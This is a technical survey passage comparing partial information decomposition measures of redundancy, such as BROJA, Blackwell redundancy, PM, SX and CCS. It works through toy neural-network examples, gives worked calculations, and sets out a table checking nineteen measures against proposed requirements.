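| Target | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
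| Two-bit copy (coloured shape) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square, yes or no | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

BROJA thus gives the result that critics of I_min wanted for the coloured shape, but it still allows independent sources to share information about a red square.

Because BROJA sets unique information to its upper limit, it gives the lowest redundancy of any continuous measure that satisfies the pairs-only assumption and keeps all four atoms non-negative. MMI gives the highest redundancy of any such measure. For the red square, BROJA and MMI both give 0.311 bits, so every measure of this kind gives the same value. For the selective and the fallible networks, BROJA gives 0.38 bits, the same as RDR, and MMI gives 0.5 bits.

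### Looking for a variable in common

It is also possible to define the shared part directly. In set theory, the intersection of several sets is the largest set that all of them contain. Kolchinsky (2022), in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, defines redundancy in the same way, as the most information about the target that any variable Q can carry while being less informative than every source:

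R = max I(Q; Y), where Q is less informative than Xᵢ for every i

This works for any number of sources. The best Q also describes the content of the shared information and not just its amount, although more than one Q may be equally good. What remains open is the meaning of "less informative". Kolchinsky shows that a stricter meaning leaves fewer candidates for Q and so can never increase redundancy. Three versions are in use, from the strictest to the loosest:

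- Q must be a function of every source, so that anyone can work out Q exactly from any one of them. Griffith and colleagues based this measure on an older quantity called Gács-Körner common information.
- Q must add nothing about the target once any one of the sources is known. Griffith and Ho proposed this version, which the literature calls I_alpha.
- Q must be a degraded version of every source in Blackwell's sense. This is Kolchinsky's own measure, Blackwell redundancy.

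MMI also fits the scheme, as the loosest version of all. It requires only that Q carry no more bits than any source does.

The three measures give different values for the label "red square". Colour and shape vary independently, so nothing that a person can deduce from the colour alone can also be deduced from the shape alone, and the Gács-Körner type of measure gives zero. For I_alpha, the best Q records whether the image is a blue circle. A person who knows that the image is blue already knows that it isn't a red square, so Q adds nothing about the label. A person who knows that it is red already knows that it isn't a blue circle, so Q again adds nothing. The same is true of the shape. This Q carries 0.123 bits about the label and corresponds to the earlier observation that "blue" and "circle" each rule out a red square. Kolchinsky points out that two earlier articles wrongly gave I_alpha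 as zero here.

Blackwell redundancy is 0.311 bits. The two networks have the same statistical relationship to the label, so a variable with that relationship is trivially a degraded version of both. I_alpha excludes this variable because it would have to match both the colour signal and the shape signal on every image, and those signals differ.

Kolchinsky also explains this difference in terms of decisions. Under the Blackwell condition, a person with Q does no better on average than a person with the source. Under the stricter I_alpha condition, this also holds on the occasions when the source gives any particular signal. The colour network meets the Blackwell condition relative to the shape network but fails the I_alpha condition. When the shape network signals "square", knowing the colour settles whether the image is a red square, which the shape network's signal can't do.

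To see what noise does, suppose the target is colour again and two networks both detect it perfectly. All three measures give 1 bit. Now suppose each network makes independent errors on 1 per cent of the images.

| Measure | Red square | Two perfect colour detectors | Two detectors with 1 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gács-Körner type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I_alpha | 0.123 | 1 | above 0.85 |
| Blackwell redundancy | 0.311 | 1 | 0.919 |

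The strictest measure falls to zero when the detectors make errors, because Q must have the same value whichever detector is used to calculate it. With errors, "red" from the first detector sometimes occurs with "blue" from the second, so Q must have the same value for both signals. "Blue" from the second detector also occurs with "blue" from the first, so Q must have that value there too. Q therefore has only one value, and a constant carries no information. Banerjee (2014), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, gives an example in which Gács-Körner common information falls from 1 bit to 0 with any amount of noise. The measure is zero whenever every combination of signals and target values is possible, which makes it nearly useless for noisy activations.

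The other two conditions tolerate errors. For I_alpha, one suitable Q takes the first detector's answer and reverses it whenever the second detector is wrong. Taking the second detector's answer and reversing it whenever the first is wrong gives the same Q, so Q is a noisy copy of either detector. It is right 98 per cent of the time. But I_alpha can be very strict in other cases. If the label counts how many of the two features (red and square) an image has, I_alpha is zero and Blackwell redundancy is 0.5 bits.

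Neither the selective network nor the fallible network is above the other in the Blackwell order. The best Q under Blackwell redundancy gives an answer for 64 per cent of the images and is right in 89 per cent of those cases. Someone with the fallible network can reproduce Q by discarding some answers at random, and someone with the selective network can do so by adding some guesses to the certain answers. Q carries 0.32 bits, less than the 0.38 bits BROJA gives, so the two measures can disagree even though both are based on the Blackwell order.

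### Gaussian data

For Gaussian data with a single number as the target, the Blackwell order ranks every pair of sources. Each source is equivalent to the target plus noise, and adding noise to the cleaner source makes it equivalent to the other. The less informative source therefore has no unique information, which explains why BROJA and several other measures reduce to MMI in this setting.

If the target consists of several numbers, one source may be more informative about some of them and the other about the rest. Venkatesh and Schamberg proposed a Gaussian measure for this case. Liardi and colleagues describe it as depending on how far one source is from being above the other in the Blackwell order, a distance statisticians call the deficiency. The deficiency is the smallest discrepancy from the other source that can be reached by adding noise to the first. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial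 Information Decomposition*, measures this discrepancy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A deficiency of zero means that some way of adding noise reproduces the other source exactly. Like BROJA, the Gaussian measure covers only two sources.

### Objections to BROJA

Some critics object that BROJA creates correlation between the sources and so overestimates redundancy. In the red square example, colour and shape are independent in the real data, but the two signals always agree in the distribution that BROJA's search selects. A quarter of the images in that distribution are impossible, because the colour network marks them as red and the shape network marks them as square, yet they are labelled as not being red squares.

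Defenders can reply that this distribution is a hypothetical, used to show that a person who can consult only one of the networks would never notice if the two were identical, because the rewards from each would be the same. That is a good reply if redundancy means that the sources are equally useful, but it is much weaker if redundancy means that they have the same content, because the real relationship between them is then part of the evidence.

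In the earlier example, one network reads colour only in photographs and the other reads it only in drawings. If the target is colour, each is right 75 per cent of the time, and their relationships to the target are identical. BROJA therefore counts all 0.189 bits as shared and none as unique, although the two networks never both read the colour of the same image. As with I_min and RDR, the shared information drops to zero if the target also records whether the image is a photograph.

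Liardi and colleagues report a related complaint that the decision problem behind the pairs-only assumption is too restrictive. It has one person, one source, and a reward that depends only on the person's action and the target. The assumption fails in a broader class of games. Suppose two players each use a network to guess the colour, and a player earns a point only by being right when the other is wrong. If one has the photograph network and the other has the drawing network, each can score on a quarter of the images. If they have duplicates of the photograph network that make the same guesses, neither can score. The relationship between each network and the target is the same in both situations, so BROJA can't distinguish them.

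A researcher who asks whether two models fail on the same images wants to know about the rival, which this game rewards along with knowledge of colour, though one could object that only knowledge of colour is information about the target. Kolchinsky holds that the pairs-only assumption suits some applications and not others. An advantage of the assumption is that the sources don't need a joint distribution. Kolchinsky gives the example of a brain region's response to a stimulus in younger and in older people. No response belongs to both groups, yet it makes sense to ask what information both carry about the stimulus. Not needing a joint distribution is also convenient for comparing a model with a person. Blackwell redundancy doesn't need one either, since its definition uses only each source's relationship to the target, although Liardi and colleagues list the measure as violating the assumption.

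BROJA's restriction to two sources is a harder problem. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't be extended to three sources within the redundancy lattice without producing negative atoms. As a partial remedy, they propose calculating the unique information of one source relative to all the others taken together. Adding another source to the comparison never increases this amount. It could show that one of ten models has information that the other nine lack even in combination, but it doesn't measure what all ten share.

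### Jumps and negative atoms

The common-variable measures cover any number of sources, but they can change abruptly and can lead to negative atoms. Suppose that 98 per cent of the images are red squares or blue circles, in equal numbers, and the other 2 per cent are red circles or blue squares, also in equal numbers. The target is the coloured shape. The colour network and the shape network carry 0.859 bits about each other, and the BROJA redundancy equals this amount, while the Blackwell redundancy is zero. Without the unusual 2 per cent, both measures would give 1 bit. A single red circle in a million images is enough to reduce Blackwell redundancy from 1 bit to zero.

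The reason is the same as for the noisy colour detectors. Kolchinsky proves that when the target is a copy of both sources, Blackwell redundancy equals Gács-Körner common information, which a single exceptional combination of source values can eliminate. The result also depends heavily on the label. By this measure, the networks share 0.859 bits each about colour and shape, but nothing about the coloured shape.

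The negative atom arises because the usual subtraction requires redundancy minus synergy to equal co-information. Co-information is 0.859 bits here, so a redundancy of zero implies a synergy of −0.859 bits. Kolchinsky rejects the subtraction and calculates synergy from a separate quantity, which gives zero in this case. The atoms then don't have to add up to the joint information, so they may not provide the full decomposition that PID was meant to give.

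Kolchinsky replies that the jumps are not necessarily a defect and happen only under particular conditions. Blackwell redundancy is continuous everywhere if the target has two values. For larger targets, it is continuous wherever all but at most one of the sources can shift the probabilities of the target's values in every possible direction. To do this, a source needs at least as many different signals as the target has values. A yes-or-no signal about four coloured shapes has too few, but a layer of activations might have enough.

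Kolchinsky later proposed a smoother version of Blackwell redundancy, called the redundancy bottleneck. Suppose someone picks a source at random, reads its signal, and passes on a processed message. Blackwell redundancy is the most information the message can carry about the target if, given the target's value, it reveals nothing about which source was picked. The redundancy bottleneck lets the message reveal a small, fixed number of bits about its source. Any allowance above zero makes the measure continuous. If the target copies two sources and those sources gradually become less correlated, Blackwell redundancy drops suddenly from 1 bit to 0, but the redundancy bottleneck with an allowance of 0.01 bits declines gradually.

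However, the researcher has to choose both the allowance and how often each source is picked, and a large allowance makes the measure count information that isn't shared. If one source is a perfect copy of a one-bit target and the other is an unrelated coin toss, Blackwell redundancy is zero, as it should be. With an allowance of 0.311 bits and both sources picked equally often, the redundancy bottleneck gives 0.5 bits, all of which comes from the perfect copy.

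## Measures that count case by case and allow negative values

BROJA counts all the information that the photograph network and the drawing network carry about colour as shared, even though the networks succeed on different images. Some researchers therefore measure the information each source gives in each individual case, decide what the sources share in that case, and then average over all cases. A source can be misleading in a particular case, so these researchers accept negative values.

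### Gains and losses on a single image

Pointwise mutual information measures how far a signal x changes the probability of the value y that the target actually has:

i(y; x) = log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)]

Suppose that the label is "red square, yes or no" and the colour network signals "red". If the image is a red square, the probability of the correct label rises from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the image is a red circle, the network is still right about the colour, but the probability of the correct label, "no", falls from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of log₂ (2/3) ≈ −0.585 bits. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, call such a signal misinformative, and add that the word doesn't imply any intention to mislead.

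The signal "blue" raises the probability of "no" from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. Weighting the three results by how often they occur gives the ordinary mutual information:

¼ · 1 + ¼ · (−0.585) + ½ · 0.415 = 0.311 bits

This average can never be negative, although some of its terms are.

A result about gambling gives the individual terms a concrete meaning. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds and a gambler spreads the whole stake over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Without a tip, the gambler always gets the stake back. With a tip, the pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the factor by which the stake changes. A gambler who hears "red" doubles the stake if the image is a red square and keeps two thirds of it if the image is a red circle. The tips increase the stake in the long run, but the gambler still loses money on the red circle. If two gamblers have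 different tips, it therefore makes sense to ask which losses they share as well as which gains.

The case for negative atoms is strongest when one source differs from another only in its errors. Suppose one network always reads colour correctly and a second gets it wrong on a quarter of the images. The first carries 1 bit about colour and the second 0.189. The networks differ only on the images the second gets wrong, so anything that belongs to the second alone must be misinformation. A pointwise measure can express this by making the shared part larger than 0.189 bits and the second network's unique part negative. BROJA can't, and gives 0.189 bits of redundancy and no unique information in the second network.

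Finn and Lizier also construct an example against measures that depend only on overall performance. In a version with two networks, one reports the colour of every photograph and gives no answer for drawings, and the other does the reverse. On every image, one network supplies a full bit and the other nothing, so they never give the same information. But each carries 0.5 bits on average, and they have the same statistical relationship to colour, so I_min and BROJA assign 0.5 bits to redundancy and 0.5 bits to synergy. The three pointwise measures below all assign no redundancy and 0.5 bits of unique information to each network.

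### PM: separate minima for information and misinformation

Finn and Lizier's own measure, PM, begins by writing pointwise mutual information as a difference between two quantities that are never negative:

i(y; x) = log₂ 1/p(x) − log₂ 1/p(x | y)

They call the first term specificity. It is larger for rarer signals, which rule out more possibilities and so can be more informative. The second term, ambiguity, is large if the signal seldom accompanies the target's actual value. In a companion paper, *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018), they derive this split from four postulates about how a signal excludes possibilities.

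PM then takes the smallest specificity of any source and the smallest ambiguity of any source, and subtracts:

r = minᵢ log₂ 1/p(xᵢ) − minᵢ log₂ 1/p(xᵢ | y)

The two minima may come from different sources. For a red circle, the colour network signals "red" and the shape network signals "circle". Each signal occurs for half of the images and so has a specificity of 1 bit. Among the three images that are not red squares, one is red and two are circles, so the ambiguity is 1.585 bits for "red" and 0.585 bits for "circle". PM gives 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits of redundancy on this image and assigns the extra bit of ambiguity to the colour network alone.

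Averaged over the four images, the redundancy is 0.561 bits, which is more than the 0.311 bits that either network carries. Each network has −0.25 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.75 bits. Finn and Lizier address worries about negative atoms by decomposing specificity and ambiguity separately. Each decomposition satisfies the Williams and Beer axioms and has only non-negative atoms, for any number of sources. Negative values appear only when one decomposition is subtracted from the other.

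### SX: what either signal could confirm

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, wanted a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so that a neural network could learn to increase or reduce it by gradient descent. Taking a minimum gets in the way of this. Their measure, shared exclusions (SX), starts instead from a statement that a person could confirm by consulting either source: "source one has the value x₁, or source two has the value x₂, or both." Redundancy is the information in that statement:

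r = log₂ [p(y | X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂) / p(y)]

The name refers to the possibilities that the statement rules out, which are those that both signals exclude. More sources add further alternatives to the statement, and a group of sources considered jointly is written as "x₁ and x₂". Like PM, SX satisfies the target chain rule and splits into two parts with non-negative atoms.

For a red circle, the statement is "red or a circle", which rules out only the blue square. Two of the three remaining images have the label "no", so the probability of the correct label falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The networks therefore share −0.170 bits for a red circle. They share the same amount for a blue square, and 0.415 bits for a red square or a blue circle. The average is 0.123 bits, the same as under I_alpha.

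Exclusive-or gives a stranger result. Suppose both sources are 1, so the target records agreement. Someone told only that "source one is 1 or source two is 1" is left with three equally likely combinations, and the sources differ in two of them. The statement lowers the probability of agreement from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂ (2/3) = −0.585 bits. Each source carries no information by itself, so each needs +0.585 bits of unique information to cancel the negative redundancy. The synergy falls to 0.415 bits. It is hard to say what this unique information could be when neither source is useful without the other.

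Makkeh and colleagues defend the negative redundancy by describing a person who receives true "or" statements without knowing whether one half is true or both halves are. In exclusive-or, there are twelve equally likely combinations of a case and a true statement about it. The person guesses the target correctly in eight of them and incorrectly in the four where both halves are true. SX averages only over those four, so the redundancy is negative. This gives the number a meaning, but only if the person doesn't know that the information is shared, because someone who knew that both halves were true would know both signals.

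### CCS: changes in surprisal that agree

Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, calculates redundancy from co-information, one case at a time. Surprisal is the logarithm of one over a value's probability, and a pointwise gain is a fall in the surprisal of the target's actual value. For each case, the common change in surprisal (CCS) depends on four numbers: the gain from the first source, the gain from the second, the gain from the pair, and the co-information, which is the sum of the first two gains minus the third. The co-information counts as redundant information if all four numbers are positive and as redundant misinformation if all four are negative. Otherwise, the redundancy is zero.

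For the label "red square", only the blue circle passes this test. Either signal alone determines the label and gains 0.415 bits. The pair also gains 0.415 bits, so the co-information is 0.415 bits. For the red circle, the signs differ because "red" makes the correct label less likely while "circle" makes it more likely. For the red square, each signal gains 1 bit and the pair gains 2, so the co-information is zero. The average redundancy is ¼ · 0.415 = 0.104 bits.

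Ince applies the CCS rule to the distribution with the highest entropy, and so the least extra structure, among those that preserve certain relationships between the variables. This distribution can differ from the actual joint distribution. Ince uses it because co-information can change through three-way patterns that no pair of variables reveals, and these patterns should not affect redundancy. In the final version of the paper, the distribution must preserve each source's relationship to the target and the joint distribution of the sources. An earlier version required it to preserve only the source-target relationships, which is the assumption behind BROJA. Ince keeps that version as an option for readers who prefer the decision-based definition of unique information, but uses the newer one for every example.

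A betting game motivates the change. Suppose that half of the images contain a red square. Two networks each detect half of these squares, with no overlap, and neither gives false alarms. Alice and Bob each follow one network's guess, and a correct guess earns one point. Whenever her network detects a square, Alice secretly doubles the stakes for both players. Bob's network always misses those squares, so Alice averages 1 point per image and Bob 0.75. If both had the same network, doubling the stakes would give Alice no advantage. Accordingly, there is no redundancy under CCS and each network has 0.31 bits of unique information, whereas under BROJA the 0.31 bits are shared.

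Finn and Lizier object that co-information mixes redundancy with synergy even in a single case. When CCS accepts a case, it counts the whole co-information as redundancy, which assumes that the case contains no synergy.

CCS can also produce negative atoms when no source is misleading, so a negative atom alone doesn't show that one was. Ince gives an example with three sources, each an independent fair bit. The target's two parts record whether the first and second sources differ and whether the second and third differ. Each pair of sources supplies one bit about the target, and the bit is different for each pair. Ince argues that these bits can't overlap, so they add up to 3, but all three sources together supply only 2. The atom at the top of the lattice must therefore be −1. Ince attributes this to mechanistic redundancy between the pairs, and Liardi and colleagues list mechanistic redundancy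 alongside misinformation as a possible meaning of negative atoms.

### Three answers to the two-bit copy

The three measures often give different values. The table gives the redundancy in bits for familiar test cases and for some of the network pairs above.

| Test case | PM | SX | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | −0.585 | 0 |
| Red square, yes or no | 0.561 | 0.123 | 0.104 |
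| Two-bit copy (coloured shape) | 1 | 0.415 | 0 |
| Colour, with one perfect network and one wrong on a quarter of images | 1 | 0.557 | 0.439 |
| Colour, with one perfect network and one that detects only shape | 1 | 0.415 | 0 |
| Colour, with photograph and drawing networks that guess when unsure | 0.585 | 0.208 | 0.085 |

In the two-bit copy, every coloured shape gives the same result, so a red square is enough to illustrate each measure. For PM, "red" and "square" each have a specificity of 1 bit. The coloured shape determines both signals, so the ambiguity is zero and the redundancy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For SX, "red or a square" leaves three of the four coloured shapes, so the probability of the red square rises from 1/4 to 1/3 and the redundancy is log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits. For CCS, each signal provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2, so the co-information and the redundancy are both 1 +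 1 − 2 = 0.

Finn and Lizier defend PM's answer with a race between four equally good horses. One gambler learns the colour of the winning horse and another learns the sex of its jockey. Each rules out two horses, bets on the other two, and doubles the stake. They back different losing horses, but this does not affect their winnings, so Finn and Lizier conclude that they had the same information about the result. A third gambler who learns both facts quadruples the stake, and PM counts this advantage as synergy. The argument works for bets on individual horses. If the bookmaker also took bets on the winner's colour alone, only the first gambler would profit from them.

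SX measures some shared information because both signals exclude the blue circle. Unlike PM, SX depends on which possibilities each signal excludes as well as how many. It therefore assigns 0.585 bits of unique information to each network and 0.415 bits of synergy to the pair.

Critics of any positive answer can appeal to independent identity, a requirement Ince proposed. They see excluding the same possibility as a side effect of learning two separate facts. Finn and Lizier respond with the renaming argument.

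PM and SX have a more serious problem when one network detects only shape. The target here is colour alone, and the shape network carries no information about it. PM nevertheless reports a full bit of redundancy between the two networks and a unique part of −1 bit for the shape network, a result that Finn and Lizier include in their table of examples. SX gives 0.415 bits of redundancy and a unique part of −0.415 bits. The statement "red or a square" does make red more likely, and a person who sees only the signal "square" can confirm that the statement is true, but for that person red and blue remain equally likely. A positive value from PM or SX therefore does not by itself show that two networks share a concept, since one of them may carry no information about it. At a minimum, a researcher would also have to report how much information each network carries by itself.

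All three measures find no redundancy between the photograph and drawing networks if the networks give no answer when unsure, but each finds some if they guess. On half of the images, one network reads the colour and the other guesses it correctly. A calculation for a single image can't distinguish a lucky guess from a real reading, because both raise the probability of the right colour. PM gives the largest value, 0.585 bits, which is about three times the 0.189 bits that each network carries. Its value is this high because at least one network is right about every image, so the smallest ambiguity always comes from a network that is right.

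Negative unique information also affects synergy. In the example with one perfect network and one that is wrong on a quarter of the images, PM gives the second network −0.811 bits of unique information and the pair +0.811 bits of synergy. These must cancel because the second network adds no information once the first is known. One can interpret the synergy as correcting the second network's errors, but a reader who sees only the synergy might conclude that both networks are necessary, when the first is sufficient.

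### How many neurons hold a label

An early application of SX to artificial networks concerned the neurons within one network. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, asked how many neurons a person must read together, on average, to get at a piece of information about an image's label. They treated each neuron in a layer as a source and the correct label as the target. Each atom has a minimum number of neurons that give access to it. This number is one for anything that some single neuron supplies and two for information that requires a pair. Representational complexity is the average of these numbers, weighted by the size of the atoms:

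C = Σ (neurons needed × bits in the atom) / total bits

C is 1 when single neurons supply all the information about the label, and it equals the number of neurons in the layer when that information is available only from all of them together.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. They restricted the activations to a few discrete levels during both training and analysis. In an ordinary network with continuous activations, almost every image produces a distinct pattern, so the mutual information between a layer and the label equals the entropy of the label, whatever the network has learned. Some earlier studies had sorted continuous activations into bins after training, but critics had shown that the resulting figures were not estimates of the network's true mutual information.

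Six neurons already give more than 7.8 million atoms, so a full decomposition was practical only for small layers. For larger ones, Ehrlich and colleagues either sampled subsets of neurons or combined neurons into groups, and they proved bounds on the error that grouping introduces. In both tasks, complexity fell during training. It also fell from each hidden layer to the next, so in later layers the label was available from fewer neurons at a time. Complexity also differed between training and test images. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) later extended SX beyond discrete activations.

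Ehrlich and colleagues chose SX because it relies only on probability theory, but they note that the definition of complexity also works with other redundancy measures. The choice of measure can change the complexity considerably. In exclusive-or, neither source alone reveals anything, so one would expect a complexity of 2, which is what PM, CCS and BROJA all give. Under SX, the redundancy and the two unique atoms add up to 0.585 bits that supposedly require only one source, so the complexity is 0.585 · 1 + 0.415 · 2 = 1.415.

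## All nineteen measures against the proposed requirements

Most researchers who proposed a redundancy measure also proposed a requirement that it meets and its rivals fail. In *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014), Griffith and Ho doubted that one measure could meet all the requirements proposed by then, and called some of them "debatable". Liardi and colleagues have since checked all 19 measures against 21 requirements. They support most verdicts with a proof or a counterexample, and a few with numerical tests.

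The requirements below do most to separate the measures, except for strong symmetry, which none of them meets.

| Requirement | What it asks | Who wanted it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains everything in an existing one | Williams and Beer, because three sources can't have more in common than two of them |
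| Local positivity | No atom is negative | Williams and Beer, because people can then read every atom as an amount of information |
| Identity | If the target is a copy of both sources, redundancy equals the mutual information between them | Harder, Salge and Polani, to distinguish equal content from equal amounts |
| Independent identity | If the target is a copy of two independent sources, redundancy is zero | Ince, to keep the core of identity without fixing the value for correlated sources |
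| Target chain rule | Redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about the first part plus redundancy about the second given the first | Bertschinger and colleagues, because mutual information obeys the same rule |
| Blackwell property | A source has no unique information if and only if the other source does at least as well in every decision | Kolchinsky, and Venkatesh and Schamberg, to tie unique information to its uses |
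| Additivity | For two unrelated systems taken together, redundancy is the sum of the separate redundancies | Rauh and colleagues, because the classical information measures are additive |
| Continuity | A small change in the probabilities changes redundancy only slightly | Rauh and colleagues, for the same reason; it also limits the damage from sampling error |
| Strong symmetry | Exchanging the target with a source changes nothing | Bertschinger and colleagues, because mutual information is symmetric |

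Additivity determines the redundancy of the two-bit copy for any measure that gives zero redundancy when one source is uninformative. If the target is only the colour of an image, the shape network carries no information about it, so redundancy is zero. The same is true with colour and shape swapped. Colour and shape vary independently, so these are two unrelated systems, and together they make up the two-bit copy. An additive measure must therefore give 0 + 0 = 0 bits for the coloured shape. All six additive measures do satisfy independent identity, while I_min, MMI and RDR give one bit and so cannot be additive.

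The Blackwell property requires 0.311 bits of redundancy for the yes-or-no label "red square", because the two networks do equally well in every decision about that label.

Strong symmetry would have the opposite effect. Suppose the target is now the shape, and the sources are the colour network and the red-square label. The colour network carries no information about shape, so any monotone measure gives zero redundancy. Under strong symmetry, swapping the target with a source would not change the redundancy, so redundancy about red squares would also have to be zero, and independent sources could never share information about a target.

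### The full comparison

A tick means that the measure meets the requirement, and a dash that it doesn't. "n/a" marks measures that cover only two sources.

| Measure | Sources | Monotonicity | Local positivity, two sources | Local positivity, three or more | Independent identity | Identity | Target chain rule | Blackwell property | Additivity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
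| I_min | any | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| MMI | any | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| RDR | any | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| BROJA | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gaussian deficiency measure | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Projection (red) | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | partly |
| Information-geometric (IG) | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | n/a | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
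| Rescaled redundancy (RR) | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | n/a | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Dependency lattice (DEP) | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Causal tensors (CT) | any | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Auxiliary variable (RAV) | any | 2 only | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Gács-Körner type | any | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
| I_alpha | any | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – |
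| Blackwell redundancy | any | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Maximum entropy (MES) | 2 | – | – | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Do-calculus | 2 | – | – | n/a | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| PM | any | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| SX | any | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| CCS | any | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |

The projection measure is continuous only if every combination of values has positive probability. Blackwell redundancy fails local positivity only under the usual subtraction. PM and SX satisfy monotonicity and local positivity in each of their two parts but not overall.

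### Eight more measures

Eight of the measures in the table appear here for the first time, apart from a brief earlier mention of rescaled redundancy. Three cases show how the measures differ. The first is the yes-or-no label "red square". In the second, one source is a network that reports the wrong colour on 10 per cent of the images, and the other source is a copy of that network with the same errors. In the third, the target is the coloured shape, and 98 per cent of the images are red squares or blue circles. The top row gives what the redundancy should be in each case under one of the requirements.

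| Measure | Red square, yes or no | Network and its exact copy | Coloured shape, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required value | 0.311 (Blackwell property) | 0.531 (monotonicity) | 0.859 (identity) |
| Projection (red) | 0.311 | 0.531 | 0.859 |
| Information-geometric (IG) | 0.083 | 0.531 | 0.942 |
| Rescaled redundancy (RR) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.980 |
| Dependency lattice (DEP) | 0.082 | 0.531 | 0.859 |
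| Causal tensors (CT) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.859 |
| Maximum entropy (MES) | 0.082 | 0.320 | 0.859 |
| Do-calculus | 0.082 | 0.320 | 0.859 |
| Auxiliary variable (RAV) | 0.123 | 0.531 | 0.859 |

Harder, Salge and Polani proposed the projection measure in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. Each signal from a source changes the probabilities of the target's values. The measure approximates these new probabilities as closely as possible with a blend of those the other source's signals would produce. The information that remains after this approximation counts as shared, and redundancy is the smaller of the amounts found in the two directions. For the ordinary two-bit copy, the best approximation to "red" is an equal blend of "square" and "circle". This makes all four coloured shapes equally likely, so no information remains. Banerjee and Griffith, in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*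 (2015), describe the same geometry in terms of unique information, which depends on how far a signal's probabilities lie from the closest blend. The measure's main limitation is that it covers only two sources.

Niu and Quinn's information-geometric measure compares the real system with two simplified ones where the target depends on only one source. It finds the weighted blend of the simplified systems that is closest to the real one. The remaining distance is synergy, and the distances from the blend to the simplified systems give the unique information. The measure's most serious failure is on independent identity. It gives zero redundancy for two fair bits, but if two independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.9, their redundancy about a copy of both is 0.118 bits. The original version also requires every combination of values to be possible, so its entries in the table above are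 limiting values.

Goodwell and Kumar designed rescaled redundancy for environmental time series, where they wanted independent sources to have no redundancy. Its formula sets the balance between co-information and MMI by how dependent the sources are:

R = R₀ + [I(X₁; X₂) / min(H(X₁), H(X₂))] · (MMI − R₀), where R₀ = max(0, co-information)

Its most telling failure is on the identity requirement. In the correlated case, co-information is already 0.859 bits, the value identity requires, but the formula adds another 0.121 bits.

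Sigtermans's causal-tensor measure treats information as travelling to the target along two routes, one from the first source through the second and the other from the second source through the first. Redundancy is the information that reaches the target by the weaker route. Independent sources have no redundancy, whatever the target, because nothing can pass between them. The measure's most serious failure is that it violates local positivity, since synergy can be negative even with two sources. PM, SX and CCS also produce negative atoms, but those have a proposed interpretation.

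James and colleagues studied the maximum-entropy measure as a variation on BROJA. They keep each source's relationship to the target and otherwise make the joint distribution as random as possible. For two networks, this is like showing them different images, drawn at random from those with the same label. Redundancy is then the mutual information between the two networks' signals. The exact copy shows that the measure fails the second half of monotonicity. When the network and its copy see different images, their errors no longer coincide and they agree only 82 per cent of the time, so redundancy is 0.320 bits instead of 0.531. The network and its copy each have 0.211 bits of unique information, and synergy is −0.211 bits. According to Liardi and colleagues, James and colleagues never meant the measure to be a full PID measure.

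The do-calculus measure has the same problem. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, replace one source with a fresh draw that depends only on the target, an idea they take from Judea Pearl's theory of interventions. They present the result as the first explicit formula to satisfy every axiom and property they list, but their list includes only the first half of monotonicity, that adding a source never increases redundancy. The second half rules out unique information in identical sources, and failing it has counted most against the measure. The formula for redundancy is the same as in the maximum-entropy measure, so for two sources only 18 of the 19 measures are distinct. Liardi and colleagues list the two as differing in differentiability (whether redundancy has a well-defined gradient), which can't be right if the formulas are the same.

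DEP, another measure by James and colleagues, corrects this fault. It calculates unique information in two ways and takes the smaller result. The first gives the same value as the maximum-entropy measure. The second also preserves the actual relationship between the sources, so it gives zero for a network and its copy. But DEP loses the Blackwell property. For the red square, it assigns 0.230 bits of unique information to each network, although neither is better than the other in any decision.

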